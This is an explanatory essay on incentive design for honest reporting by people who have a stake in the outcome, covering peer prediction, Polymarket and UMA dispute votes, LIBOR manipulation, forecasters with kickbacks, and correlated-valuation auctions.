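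| Share of customers who are always honest | Advantage of honesty if all the others say "bad" | K must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.067K | 3.0 |
| 20% | 0.048K | 4.2 |
| 10% | 0.043K | 4.6 |
| 1% | 0.040K | 4.96 |

In this example, K never has to exceed 5 as long as some customers are honest, however small their share. The company does not need to know who the honest customers are. As others start telling the truth, the required K falls, so the incentive to join them grows.

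However, the calculation assumes that customers care only about averages. With 10% honest and K at 4.6, a customer who says "good" has an 8% chance of winning about $53 and a 92% chance of losing $4.60. If she says "bad", she has a 92% chance of winning 40 cents. On average, saying "good" is better by just enough to offset the 20 cents she loses on her refund, but a cautious customer would probably refuse the gamble.

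Goel and colleagues estimated what the scheme would save a company, using measurements of 5,825 web services by 339 trusted observers. They counted a response within one second as good, which made about 84% of the observations good. In a second test, based on data transfer speed, 78% were good. They then treated the observers as customers who would all say "bad" without a side payoff. If everyone had been honest for free, payments would have fallen by about 84% in the first test and 78% in the second. With about 40 reporters per service, the scheme saved nearly as much. The savings fell when some reporters kept lying, but were still significant when 10% did. They also started lower when K was large enough to remove the bad equilibrium.

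Goel and colleagues assigned the reporters' behaviour themselves, so their simulations show only that the scheme would be cheap if people responded to it as the theory predicts. Many of Gao's candy players settled on the most profitable uninformative equilibrium. In Goel's scheme, that equilibrium pays more than four times as much as honesty, and "bad" is an obvious answer for reporters to agree on.

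### Bets settled by a vote

In prediction markets, people use real money to trade shares that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not. Someone must report whether it happened, and the reporters may own shares. In some of these markets the reporters' answer is final, whereas in the next section, "An expert with a stake in the decision", the designer can check a forecast against what happened.

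Polymarket, a large prediction market, settles many of its bets through a system called UMA. Anyone can propose an answer by putting down a bond, typically $750. If nobody objects, the answer stands. If someone challenges it with an equal bond, people who own UMA's tokens vote, with votes weighted by the tokens they have staked. The vote takes 48 to 96 hours, according to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026). Voters on the winning side earn a reward, and those on the losing side forfeit part of their stake.

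According to UMA's older documentation, the vote is safe only if corrupting it would cost more than the attacker could gain. UMA defines the cost as the price of 51% of the tokens used to vote, and the gain as the most an attacker could make from all the contracts that rely on the vote. If an attacker could make $10 million, the tokens used to vote must be worth about $20 million. UMA planned to maintain this margin by charging fees and using them to buy and destroy tokens, which would raise the price of the rest.

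This differs from the basic inequality because the price of the tokens is not a penalty. An attacker who buys 51% of them still owns them after the vote, and loses money only if their price falls. Someone who already owns enough tokens does not have to buy any. *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralized prediction markets, found that five accounts controlled 45.6% of UMA's votes and 13 controlled more than 65%, which is enough to pass a vote.

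The forfeited stakes do not deter a successful attacker either. UMA treats the winning answer as correct, so if the liars win, the honest voters lose part of their stakes. In the basic inequality, the probability that a successful lie is contradicted is 0, so no K is large enough.

A Polymarket bet went wrong in this way in March 2025. About $7 million had been traded on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. No agreement had been reached, but someone proposed the answer "yes", and it survived a challenge. The market's probability of a deal jumped from 9% to 100% between March 24 and 25, according to *Polymarket, UMA Communities Lock Horns After $7M Ukraine Bet Resolves*. Web3 Is Going Just Great, a website that tracks failures in the cryptocurrency industry, reports in *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution;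 refuses refunds* that a large token holder cast many "yes" votes. Polymarket acknowledged that the result was not what its users had expected, but refused to refund them.

Anyone who bought "yes" at 9 cents before the jump made 91 cents a share. A voter with 100,000 of those shares would have gained $91,000, while the person who proposed the answer risked only $750.

A month later, UMA's *The Economics of Truth* (2025) argued that honesty is the most profitable strategy in its system, on the grounds that 98.6% of requests settle without a dispute. This is weak evidence, because most questions have an obvious answer that nobody has the votes or the motive to overturn. The vote could still fail when someone has both. UMA also supports its approach by citing Infochain, a related system that Goel and Faltings helped design. But the R/(nδ) condition works because each reporter has little influence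 on the result, which is not true of the largest holders of UMA's tokens.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, measured how often the stakes were too small. For 3,029 disputed Polymarket markets, they compared the value of all open bets with the stake needed to control the vote, which now requires a 65% majority. In 24 markets, the open bets were worth more than that stake. The comparison overstates what an attacker could gain, because nobody is likely to own every losing share, but it also overstates the cost, because an attacker who wins the vote keeps her stake.

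Most disputes seem less sinister. Of 3,323 votes that Liu and colleagues examined, 54% ended with the verdict that someone had proposed an answer too early. The first "yes" in the Ukraine market may have been such a mistake, but that case is unusual because the vote did not correct it.

### Supplying the missing penalty

Augur, an older prediction market platform, punishes a lying majority differently. *Augur* (Peterson, Krug and colleagues, 2015) describes a system in which people stake tokens on the answer they believe is true. Anyone who disagrees can stake tokens on another answer, but each reversal requires a larger stake. If the first reporter stakes 100 tokens on "yes", it takes 200 to change the answer to "no", 300 more to change it back, and 600 more to change it again. The amounts are set so that whoever successfully disputes a false answer earns a 50% return from the losers' stakes.

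If a single challenge reaches 2.5% of all tokens, the system splits into separate versions, one for each possible answer, and every token holder must choose one. Peterson and colleagues expect traders to avoid any version with a false answer, since they could not trust it to settle their next bet. Its tokens would then become worthless, so even a majority would lose by lying.

The threat works only if traders notice the lie and care enough to leave. Liu and colleagues also point out that a fall in a token's value is not tied to what an attacker gains from a particular bet, and does not compensate the people who lost money. They propose a more direct penalty. Voters still settle disputes, but anyone who thinks the result is wrong can put down a bond and appeal to a trusted reviewer. The reviewer takes the stakes of those who voted for a false answer and uses them to compensate those who lost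 money, but does not reverse the result.

An attacker must now risk at least 65% of the stake behind a vote. If she could gain $1 million from a false answer, the total stake must be at least $1 million/0.65, or about $1.54 million. The rules must also prevent voters from staking the same money on two bets at once. A voter with $1 million could safely provide $600,000 of the required stake for either of two bets, but not for both, because an attack on both could bring in $1.2 million and cost her only $1 million.

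Voters also need a reason to take part, since checking an answer takes time. Liu and colleagues used data from past disputes to simulate the rewards needed to attract enough stake. If checking costs a voter $1 on average, a reward of about $120 is enough for 99% of the markets that can be secured. If it costs $4, about $480 is enough, which is still less than one forfeited bond. The checking costs are assumptions, because voting records do not show how much effort voters put in.

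The proposal relies on someone who can find out the truth, which peer prediction was meant to make unnecessary. It also requires the question to have a true answer. In June 2026, a $345 million market on a peace deal with Iran ended in a dispute because an interim agreement might not count as "permanent" (Dina 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*). Liu and colleagues accept that their penalties make no sense when the wording of a bet allows more than one answer, and they recommend clearer rules.

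UMA's token holders still decide Polymarket disputes by vote, according to *Whether Is Not When* (2026), a study of Polymarket prices published in October. In July, Vigna (2026), in *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines*, reported on a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's settlement process is open to manipulation.

### Banks that reported their own interest rates

The London Interbank Offered Rate, or LIBOR, was a much larger case. Before it was phased out, it was meant to show the average rate at which large banks could borrow from each other. Each day, a panel of banks reported their borrowing rates, and the administrator discarded the highest and lowest quarter and averaged the rest. Contracts worth more than $300 trillion depended on the result, including many held by the panel banks.

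A bank's outside gain had the same form as the customer's refund. If LIBOR is a simple average of n reports, a bank that raises its report by one point raises LIBOR by 1/n of a point. It then gains 1/n times its exposure, which is the amount it earns when LIBOR rises by one point. But the exposure can be very large, and it can also be negative, in which case the bank gains when LIBOR falls. The administrator does not know whether any given bank wants LIBOR to rise or fall.

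Banks took advantage of this. *A Mechanism for LIBOR* (Coulter, Shapiro and Zimmerman, 2017) reports that fines had passed $9 billion by January 2017, including $3.5 billion for Deutsche Bank and $1.5 billion for UBS. One trader was sentenced to 11 years in prison. The British regulator found more than 1,000 improper submissions that UBS had made on its own, and traders' messages show that banks also worked together. During the financial crisis, banks had a second reason to lie, because LIBOR submissions were published immediately and a high rate suggested that a bank was in trouble. The paper cites Youle's estimate that manipulation lowered LIBOR by 0.08 percentage points between 2007 and 2009.

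They propose calculating LIBOR from the rates on actual loans. A bank could still distort LIBOR by borrowing at an unusually high or low rate, but it would lose money by doing so. To detect such loans, the administrator needs an honest estimate of the market rate, which it gets by asking the banks a different question after it has set LIBOR.

The administrator asks each bank for the lowest rate at which it would lend to each of the others, and then draws a rate at random. If the random rate is at or above the rate a bank asked for, that bank may have to lend at the random rate. The loan goes to the administrator, which repays it only if the other bank would have repaid a similar loan. Suppose a bank would profit from any rate above 3%. If it asks for 3.5% and the administrator draws 3.2%, it misses a profitable loan. If it asks for 2.5% and the administrator draws 2.8%, it may have to lend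 at a loss. It therefore does best to state 3%. As with Jack and Jill's payments for the painting, a bank's answer affects whether the deal happens but not the price.

A bank's exposure gives it no reason to lie at this stage, because LIBOR is already fixed and the answers are not used to calculate it. The administrator combines the answers with the rates on other banks' loans to calculate a comparison rate for each bank, leaving out anything that bank said or did. It then fines the bank for each of its loans, in proportion to the square of the difference between the loan's rate and the comparison rate.

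Unlike the internet company's side payoff, this fine never stops manipulation completely. Suppose that raising the rate on one loan by a basis point (0.01 percentage points) brings a bank $1,000 through its effect on LIBOR. Paying x basis points more than the market rate costs it $50x² in extra interest and favours. If the comparison rate equals the market rate, the fine adds (K/2)x² dollars. The bank's profit is highest at

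x = 1,000/(100 + K).

Without a fine, it distorts the rate by 10 basis points. The distortion falls to 1 basis point with K = 900 and to 0.1 basis points with K = 9,900. It never reaches zero because the gain from a distortion is proportional to its size, while the fine is proportional to its square, so the fine for a very small distortion is less than the gain. The internet company's customers could only say "good" or "bad", so they could not tell a very small lie.

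Coulter and colleagues therefore recommend the largest fine that the law allows. Assuming that exposures average out to zero across banks, they prove that this fine would make LIBOR correct on average, although individual banks would still distort it. Adding banks helps more than adding loans. If the panel doubles while each bank makes half as many loans, the expected squared error due to the banks' exposures halves.

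If most banks want to push the rate in the same direction, their distortions no longer cancel out. The administrator can correct for this only if it knows the banks' average exposure, and during a crisis it may not. The model also assumes that the banks know the market rate for every loan on the panel. Nobody has tried the mechanism on real banks.

Collusion is another weakness. Two banks with similar exposures could lend to each other at false rates, though the administrator would still fine them for straying from the comparison rate. If they deal with each other only once, they have no reason to lie in the second stage, because LIBOR is already set and a false answer could lose them a profitable loan. But banks on the same panel deal with each other every day. Each can threaten to stop cooperating if the other tells the truth, so they may be able to falsify the comparison rate as well.

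## An expert with a stake in the decision

When token holders vote on how a bet ended, nobody checks their answer against an independent fact. A weather forecast is easier to check, because people can see whether it rains. A proper scoring rule makes honesty the best choice for a forecaster who cares only about her score. But people usually ask for a forecast to help them make a decision, and the forecaster may care about that decision too.

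*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor planning a ceremony. She will hold it in the park if the chance of rain is low, and rent a banquet hall if the chance is above some threshold. She asks the local weather forecaster, who is related to the hall's owner and gets a small kickback if the mayor rents it.

Suppose the threshold is 0.6, the kickback is $10, and the forecaster thinks the chance of rain is 0.5. The mayor pays him by the quadratic rule with K = 100. Saying 0.6 instead of 0.5 lowers his expected payment by 100 × 0.1² = $1 but earns him the $10 kickback, so he lies.

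### When the mayor knows about the kickback

Boutilier solves this with a compensation rule, which pays a proper score minus the expert's benefit from the decision. If the mayor rents the hall, she subtracts $10 from the forecaster's pay. The deduction cancels the kickback and leaves only the score, so honesty is best at any K above 0. If the kickback depends on the weather, she subtracts the amount for the weather that occurred. Boutilier proves that every payment rule that makes honesty best for all beliefs has this form.

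The mayor does not have to reveal her threshold. She can promise to deduct from the forecaster's reward whatever he gains from her decision, and he can check the deduction afterwards. If she only kept the threshold secret, he would have to guess it, which would give him less reason to lie but still some.

However, the deduction may make him refuse to take part. If K is $1, a forecaster who expects rain earns less than $1 from his score and then loses $10. If he thinks the mayor will rent the hall without his advice, he would give up a sure $10 by taking part. To guarantee his participation, she must ensure that he ends up with at least $10 on average, whatever he believes. The cheapest way is to match the kickback by paying him $10 if the ceremony is in the park and nothing if it is in the hall, plus a small score to make honesty strictly better. Boutilier advises asking an expert who wants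 the same decision as the mayor, whose stake is small compared with hers, or who has to answer, such as an employee.

Asking several experts in turn adds to the cost. In one kind of prediction market, each forecaster revises the previous forecast and pays her predecessor's score, so the organizer pays only the last one. That payment is no longer enough when forecasters have stakes, because a forecaster who likes the decision the current forecast would lead to has to give it up to correct the forecast. Boutilier finds that even if all the experts have the same stake, the mayor seems to need a subsidy that grows in proportion to the number of experts.

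### When she does not

A forecaster is unlikely to volunteer that he takes kickbacks. To see what the mayor can do without knowing his stake, start with a decision that changes gradually. Suppose she orders more tents the higher the forecast is, and the forecaster's cousin rents out tents. If the forecaster believes p and reports r, he gains b(r − p) from the extra tents and loses K(r − p)² from his score. The difference is largest at

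r = p + b/(2K).

With b = 10 and K = 100, a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 reports 0.75. With K = 1,000, he reports 0.705. Raising K shrinks the lie but never eliminates it, for the same reason that the LIBOR fine could not stop manipulation completely.

A different scoring rule would not solve the problem. Suppose that for a report of r, the mayor pays some amount if the day is dry and w(r) more if it rains. Take any two probabilities, p and a higher one, r. A forecaster who wants more tents must not gain by saying r when he believes p. One who wants fewer tents must not gain by saying p when he believes r. Either lie brings an outside gain of b(r − p). Adding the two honesty conditions gives

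(r − p) × (w(r) − w(p)) ≥ 2b(r − p), or w(r) − w(p) ≥ 2b.

So w has to rise by 2b between any two reports, however close. With a continuous range of reports, the number of such steps is unlimited, so no finite payments are large enough. The argument relies on the mayor not knowing which way the forecaster leans. If she knew that he gained exactly b, she could subtract it.

She can restore exact honesty by allowing only some reports, such as multiples of 0.1. If the allowed reports are a distance d apart, the smallest possible lie gains bd and costs Kd², so honesty is best when

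K > b/d.

With b = 10, K must exceed 100 for multiples of 0.1 and 1,000 for whole percentages. No other rule with the same range of payments can support a finer grid, because w still has to rise by 2b at every step.

However, this guarantee covers only beliefs on the grid. A forecaster who believes 0.71 has to round, and his stake affects the rounding because he picks the allowed report nearest to p + b/(2K). He reports 0.8 when K = 110 and 0.7 when K = 1,000. At K = 1,000, only about 5% of beliefs are close enough to a midpoint between allowed reports for the stake to change the rounding.

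### A yes-or-no decision

The choice between the park and the hall is harder to protect, because a tiny lie can change the decision. Let B be what the hall is worth to the forecaster. If his belief is below the threshold, he can get B by raising his report just to the threshold. Under the quadratic rule, he does so whenever his belief is within √(B/K) of the threshold. With B = 10 and K = 1,000, he lies if his belief is between 0.5 and 0.6. To halve this range, the mayor must make K four times as large.

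Boutilier proves a general version of this square-root bound and points out that the mayor needs strong incentives only near the threshold, because other lies do not affect her decision. She can create these incentives with a bet that applies only if the forecast is 0.6 or higher. The forecaster then receives 0.4K if it rains and pays 0.6K if it does not. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is p expects to gain K(p − 0.6) from the bet, so moving his forecast across the threshold now costs him K times the distance between his belief and the threshold, instead of K times the square of that distance. He lies only if his belief is within B/K of the threshold.

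| K | Beliefs he misreports under the quadratic rule (B = 10) | Beliefs he misreports under the bet |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.284 to 0.6 | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.59 to 0.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.568 to 0.6 | 0.599 to 0.6 |

The remaining lies do limited harm, because the mayor is almost indifferent between the park and the hall near her threshold. Suppose the park is worth $200 more to her than the hall for each percentage point the chance of rain is below 60%. With K = 1,000, the worst lie costs her $2,000 under the quadratic rule and $200 under the bet.

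Knowing the stake approximately also helps. If she knows that the kickback is between $8 and $12, she can subtract $10, and the forecaster's remaining stake is at most $2. She can then get the same accuracy with a fifth of the K under either rule.

Boutilier also suggests that a strong enough scoring rule would make the forecaster honest if the mayor chose by lottery, with the chance of renting the hall rising gradually with the forecast. But under the quadratic rule, the forecaster still gains from a small lie, because even a small change in his forecast changes the chance of renting the hall. If that chance rises evenly from 0 at a forecast of 0.5 to 1 at a forecast of 0.7, b is 10/0.2 = 50. With K = 1,000, the forecaster adds 0.025 to his forecast, which raises the chance of renting the hall by 12.5 percentage points. The lottery also means that the mayor will sometimes choose the option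 she thinks is worse.

### Twenty experts and a flood barrier

Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2023), in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, ask how well any payment scheme can do when the designer doesn't know the experts' stakes. In their example, a city asks several experts how likely an extreme storm is in the next five years. It then spends $30 million plus $100 million times the average forecast on flood barriers. An expert with ties to a construction company may want the city to spend more, while one whose property would lose value next to a barrier may want it to spend less.

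Let n be the number of experts, M the city's budget for paying them, and L the $100 million by which spending rises as the average forecast goes from 0 to 1. Suppose one expert gains c for every dollar the city spends. If the city divides its budget equally and uses the quadratic rule, each expert's K is M/n. Raising one forecast by the full range from 0 to 1 adds L/n to spending, so this expert's b is cL/n, and she shades her forecast by

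b/(2K) = cL/(2M).

The number of experts cancels out. With more of them, each has less reason to be honest but also less to gain from lying. Her lie then moves the city's spending by L/n times its size, which is

cL²/(2Mn).

For example, suppose the city has $5 million to reward 20 experts, and one of them gains a cent for every dollar the city spends. She overstates the risk by 0.1, and the city spends $500,000 too much. If she were the only expert, she would overstate the risk by the same amount, and the city would spend $10 million too much. Doubling the reward budget halves the overspending. Making spending half as responsive to the forecasts cuts the overspending to a quarter, but then the city also responds less to real danger.

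If several experts have stakes, c is the sum of those stakes. Adding experts therefore helps only if the new ones have little at stake. If each of the 20 gains a cent per dollar, the city again spends $10 million too much.

Wüthrich and colleagues prove that no scheme can avoid this problem. They allow any way of turning forecasts into spending and any payments that would keep a disinterested expert honest. Whatever the city chooses, there are beliefs and stakes for which every equilibrium leads to the wrong spending. For small stakes, the error is at least

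(1/16) × (c/M) × sensitivity,

where sensitivity measures how much spending changes as the experts revise their forecasts one after another. For the flood barrier, it grows in proportion to L²/n, apart from a factor that depends on the logarithm of n. The theorem therefore has nearly the same form as the formula for the quadratic rule, but the constants are far apart. With 20 experts and the numbers above, it guarantees an error of only about $15,000, compared with $500,000 under the quadratic rule, so a better scheme may exist.

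The error can be worse when spending jumps suddenly. If the city plans to spend an extra $100 million once the forecast passes a threshold, then at any budget, some beliefs lead to an error of at least a sixteenth of the jump, or $6.25 million. A larger budget narrows the range of beliefs that experts misreport, but they will still misreport beliefs close enough to the threshold. The city could instead raise spending gradually as the forecast rises, but that would change its original plan.

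Wüthrich and colleagues propose a payment rule that gives the strongest incentives where forecasts have the most influence. Suppose spending stays at its minimum for forecasts below 0.4, rises evenly up to 0.6 and then stays at its maximum. A lie between 0.4 and 0.6 costs three times as much as it would if spending rose evenly over the whole range, and a lie elsewhere costs half as much. The city can use this rule without knowing the experts' stakes, their data or what they believe about each other.

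When spending rises evenly over the whole range, as in the original example, the proposed rule is the quadratic rule plus a flat payment. With $5 million for 20 experts, an expert who reports 0.9 receives about $125,000 if the storm comes and $50,000 if it does not. For this example, Wüthrich and colleagues prove that the error is at most 6(c/M)(L²/n). For a broader family of decisions that change in straight lines, their rule is within a constant and a logarithmic factor of the best possible.

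Wüthrich and colleagues also tried the rule in a simulation of a lender who asks local people which borrowers will repay. To make it realistic, they used data from loans of about $80 that they had made to 75 farmers in Uganda, 85% of whom repaid in full. The rule could raise the lender's profit, but a simulation can't show how real advisers would respond to the payments.

### When an outsider pays the experts

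The experts discussed so far have their own stakes in the decision. If an expert's stake is instead a bribe, the city can prevent lying completely, because the briber has to pay for the lies.

Suppose a construction company earns a profit of v for every dollar the city spends, and promises an expert c for every dollar. The bribe adds cL²/(2Mn) to spending under the quadratic rule. But the company must pay c on everything the city spends, including what it would have spent anyway. If honest forecasts would lead to spending of A, the company's profit is

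(v − c) × (A + cL²/(2Mn)).

Even a very small bribe reduces this profit if A is at least vL²/(2Mn). The city always spends at least $30 million, so it can deter every bribe by setting M so that

M ≥ vL²/(2n × $30 million).

With a profit of 5 cents per dollar and 20 experts, this is about $420,000. Wüthrich and colleagues prove a result that covers many other spending plans but requires a larger budget. By their formula, the city needs $100 million with one expert, $5 million with 20 and $1 million with 100. They also prove that if the budget is too small compared with v, no scheme can ensure that the city always spends the right amount.

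The proof covers only bribes based on the city's total spending. If the city might spend nothing, such a bribe could cost the company almost nothing, and the formula gives no finite budget. The company could create the same situation by paying only for spending above $30 million. The expert would have the same reason to lie, but the bribe would cost the company very little when honest forecasts are low.

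Spreading a small budget over many experts also weakens each expert's incentive. Wüthrich and colleagues note that experts may then put less effort into their forecasts, an effect their model leaves out. With 100 experts and $1 million, an expert who misstates her belief by 0.1 loses about $17 on average, and the theory assumes that she notices and cares about this loss.

### An experiment with two urns

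Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether people respond to such small differences. They showed University of Pittsburgh students a red urn and a blue urn, told them the chance that a random draw would select the red one, such as 8 in 10, and then asked them to state that chance. Everyone therefore knew the right answer, and nobody had an outside gain from giving a different one.

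Danz and colleagues used the binarized scoring rule to turn a student's report into a chance of winning $8. The rule converts a quadratic score into a lottery with a single prize, like the one for the plumber's customers. If the chance of red is 0.8 and she says 0.8, she wins with probability 0.96 if the urn is red and 0.36 if it is blue, or 0.84 overall. If she says 0.7, her overall chance is 0.83, so the lie costs her 8 cents on average.

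Danz and colleagues told all the students that honesty would give them the best chance of winning, but varied how much else the students learned about the payments. Each group had about 60 students, who played ten rounds.

| What students learned about the payments | False reports | False reports when the chance of red was not 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Only that honesty was best | 21.7% | 20.3% |
| A description of the method, without the chances of winning | 24.5% | 27.8% |
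| The chances of winning for each report | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| The same, plus a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% |

Explaining the incentives in detail nearly doubled the rate of false reports. Of the students who knew only that honesty was best, half told the truth in every round, compared with 15% of those who saw the chances of winning. Another group started with no details but saw after each round the chance of winning they had earned. Their rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

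The extra false reports were mostly too close to 50%. A student who reports 0.7 instead of 0.8 lowers her chance of winning by 5 percentage points if the urn is red and raises it by 15 if it is blue. That can appeal to someone who does not weigh the two cases by their probabilities, or who wants a decent chance either way. The calculator removed the pull towards 50% but not all of the extra false reports. A student's attitude to risk did not predict her false reports.

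Danz and colleagues also gave 162 people the same choices as plain lotteries, without asking for a belief, and most did not choose the lottery with the best overall chance. With the ordinary quadratic rule, false reports were again more common when people saw the details (39.2%) than when they did not (25.6%).

These errors can change a study's conclusions. In a repeat of a well-known experiment on competition, men rated their chance of winning a contest 15 percentage points higher than women of similar ability rated theirs. When participants saw the details of the payments, the measured gap fell to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant.

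The prize was always $8, so the experiment does not show whether a much larger K would have kept students honest. It also provides little evidence about professional forecasters, who have more practice with probabilities. But the result is a problem for any scheme that depends on people noticing a small loss. Hiding the details is an awkward solution, since the incentives are supposed to be the reason for honesty.

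Danz and colleagues recommend asking less precise questions with clearer rewards, such as whether a probability is above a cutoff. The mayor could do this by offering the forecaster the bet on rain and letting him accept or refuse. The evidence that this works better is limited. The original competition experiment paid participants $1 for correctly guessing their own rank, and its results resembled those of the group that did not see the payment details.

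## Bidders whose valuations are correlated

The mayor could keep her forecaster honest cheaply if she knew about his kickback, because she could subtract it from his pay. In an auction, the rules can create the gain from lying, since a bidder who understates an object's value to her may get it for less. The seller can choose rules that remove this gain, or leave it in place and add a bet that costs a liar more than she gains. Rules that remove the gain work whatever the bidders believe about each other, but they usually leave the winner some of the profit. Side bets sometimes let the seller take all of it.

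### Paying for the harm a report does

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose Ann values a piano at $70 and Ben values it at $50. If both bid honestly, Ann wins, pays $50 and gains $20. Any other bid above $50 gives her the same result, but if she bids below $50, she loses the auction and gains nothing. If Ben bids $80, he wins but pays $70 for a piano worth $50 to him. As with Jack and Jill, honesty is a dominant strategy because a bidder's own bid does not set her price.

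The $50 is also the harm that Ann's bid does to Ben, who would otherwise have had a piano worth $50 to him. Ben's bid does not keep the piano from anyone, so he pays nothing.

Clarke payments extend this idea to any joint decision. Each player states what every option is worth to her, and the designer picks the option with the highest total. Each player then pays the amount by which her report makes the others worse off. Suppose three neighbours must choose between a playground and a car park. The playground is worth $60 to Ada and nothing to the others, while the car park is worth $40 to Bea, $10 to Cy and nothing to Ada. The designer picks the playground, by $60 to $50. Without Ada, Bea and Cy would have got the car park, worth $50 to them, so Ada pays $50. If Bea claims $60 instead of $40, the car park wins by $70 to $60. Ada then loses $60 and Cy gains $10, so Bea pays $50 for something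 worth $40 to her.

*Sequential mechanism design* (Apt and Estévez-Fernández, 2018) gives a short proof that lying never benefits a player. After her payment, a player's result equals her own true value plus the values the others report, minus an amount she cannot influence. If she is honest, the designer picks the option that maximizes this sum, even if the others lie. If the others are honest too, that option also has the highest true total value. The outside gain g is therefore never positive, so the designer does not need a side payoff with a scale K.

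However, Apt and Estévez-Fernández show that when players report in turn, honesty may not be a player's only dominant strategy. If Cy reports last and has heard the other two figures, he can see that the playground will win. He can then lower Ada's payment from $50 to $40, at no cost to himself, by claiming that the car park is worth nothing to him.

The seller of the piano has a different complaint, since he receives $50 for something worth $70 to Ann. Charging the winner her own bid would get him $70 if Ann bid honestly, but it would also give her a reason to bid less.

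### A bet on the other bidder's report

Suppose each of two bidders is equally likely to have a high or a low valuation, and their valuations match with probability 1/2 + e. A bidder can infer nothing about the other's valuation from her own if e is 0, and can infer it exactly if e is 1/2.

The seller requires a bidder who reports "high" to accept a bet. She wins (1/2 − e)K if the other bidder also reports "high", and loses (1/2 + e)K otherwise. If the other bidder is honest, the bet's average value to an honest bidder is

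(1/2 + e)(1/2 − e)K − (1/2 − e)(1/2 + e)K = 0.

A bidder with a low valuation who reports "high" has a smaller chance of a match, so the bet is worth

(1/2 − e)²K − (1/2 + e)²K = −2eK.

The same bet on "low" deters lies in the other direction. Honesty is a best reply when 2eK ≥ g, or

K ≥ g/(2e).

The required stakes grow without limit as the correlation fades.

| e | K needed when g = 1 | Amount won if the reports match | Amount lost if they differ |
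|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 24.50 | 25.50 |
| 0.001 | 500 | 249.50 | 250.50 |

Unlike the plumber website, the seller can collect losses as well as pay winnings, so honest bidders cost him nothing on average.

Myerson's *Optimal Auction Design* (1981) contains an early example. Two bidders each value an object at $100 or $10, and their valuations match with probability 2/3, so e is 1/6. The seller sells the object to the highest bidder at her stated valuation and breaks ties at random. A bidder with a valuation of $100 makes no profit if she is honest. If she claims $10, she gets the object only when the other bidder also reports $10 and she wins the tie. This happens with probability 1/3 × 1/2 and gives her a profit of $90, so g is $15 and K must be at least 15/(1/3) = 45.

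When K is 45, a bidder who reports $10 receives $15 if the other also reports $10, and pays $30 if the other reports $100. A liar loses $15 on average from this bet, which cancels her gain from lying. The seller earns $70 on average, which equals the average of the higher valuation. An ordinary second-price auction would earn him $40 on average.

Honesty is again not the only equilibrium. In another, both bidders always claim $10. One of them then receives $15 and the other receives $5 and the object, so the seller gives away the object and $20. Myerson notes that honesty is the only equilibrium in some other auctions with the same revenue.

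### When the seller can take everything

Cremer and McLean (1985), in *Optimal Selling Strategies under Uncertainty for a Discriminating Monopolist*, generalized Myerson's example, giving conditions under which a seller can take the full surplus, meaning the whole value that the sale creates. The seller then earns as much on average as he would if he knew every bidder's valuation, so the bidders' private information brings them no profit. Cremer and McLean (1988), in *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*, worked out exactly when this is possible.

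A second-price auction with an added lottery can achieve this. In Myerson's example, the seller could pay each bidder $30 if the other bids $10 and charge her $60 if the other bids $100. A bidder's own bid does not affect her lottery, so honesty remains a dominant strategy. If her valuation is $10, the lottery pays her nothing on average. If it is $100, the lottery costs her $30 on average, which is the profit she expects from the auction. Kushnir proves that when valuations are correlated, a designer can replace any rules that make honesty an equilibrium with rules that make it dominant, without lowering any player's average result.

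The general condition concerns what bidders believe about each other. *Maximizing Revenue with Limited Correlation* (Albert, Conitzer and Lopomo, 2016) describes the 1985 version, in which the beliefs that go with one valuation cannot be a weighted sum of the beliefs that go with other valuations. The 1988 version is enough if the seller needs honesty only as an equilibrium. *Surplus Extraction with Behavioral Types* (Pastrian, 2021) states that version as requiring that no type's beliefs be a weighted average of other types' beliefs.

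Suppose the seller in an auction for a search advertisement can bet with an advertiser on whether the click rate will be good or bad. Advertisers with low, medium and high valuations believe the click rate will be good with probability 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 respectively. The medium belief is an equal mixture of the other two, so a bet that is worth zero to a medium advertiser and loses money for a low one must make money for a high one. The seller therefore cannot design a bet that is worth zero to a medium advertiser and punishes both of the other types for claiming to be medium.

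Albert and colleagues show that the seller may still be able to take everything, depending on the valuations. Suppose the low, medium and high valuations are $10, $60 and $100. The seller can charge an advertiser who claims to be medium $160 after a good click rate and pay her $40 after a bad one. On average, this contract costs a low advertiser $20, a medium one $60 and a high one $100, so nobody gains by falsely claiming to be medium. If the medium valuation is $50 instead, the seller can no longer take everything. Any contract that costs a medium advertiser $50 and a low one at least $10 costs a high one at most $90, so a high advertiser gains at least $10 by lying.

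A few reliably honest bidders would also solve this problem. Pastrian proves that the seller can ignore mixtures that involve types who always tell the truth. If advertisers with high valuations never lie, the seller can take the whole surplus even when the medium valuation is $50.

Cremer and McLean doubted that real sellers could do this. They wrote that economic intuition and informal evidence suggested the result was "counterfactual" (quoted in Nishimura 2022, *An Experimental Study of Crémer–McLean Auctions*). Much of the later research tries to explain why.

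### Bidders who cannot afford the bet or dislike risk

In Myerson's example, a bidder who values the object at $10 must risk losing $30. If valuations matched with probability 0.51 instead of 2/3, she would risk losing about $560. At that probability, the lottery added to a second-price auction would either charge a bidder about $1,125 or pay her about $1,080, although the object is worth at most $100.

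*Extraction of the Surplus in Standard Auctions* (Amarante, 2003) credits Robert with showing that full surplus extraction fails if bidders have limited liability or dislike risk. *Optimal Pricing with Unreliable Signals* (2026) also notes that full extraction is generally impossible if no bidder may ever lose money.

If bidders can't lose enough money to make lying unprofitable, the seller can accept less revenue. Suppose bidders in Myerson's example can lose at most $20. The largest possible bet then costs a liar $10 on average, which is less than the $15 he gains by lying. If the seller sells the object only two times in three when both bidders report $10, the gain from lying falls to $10, which the bet cancels. The seller still earns about $68.89 on average, compared with $70 when he can use the full bet.

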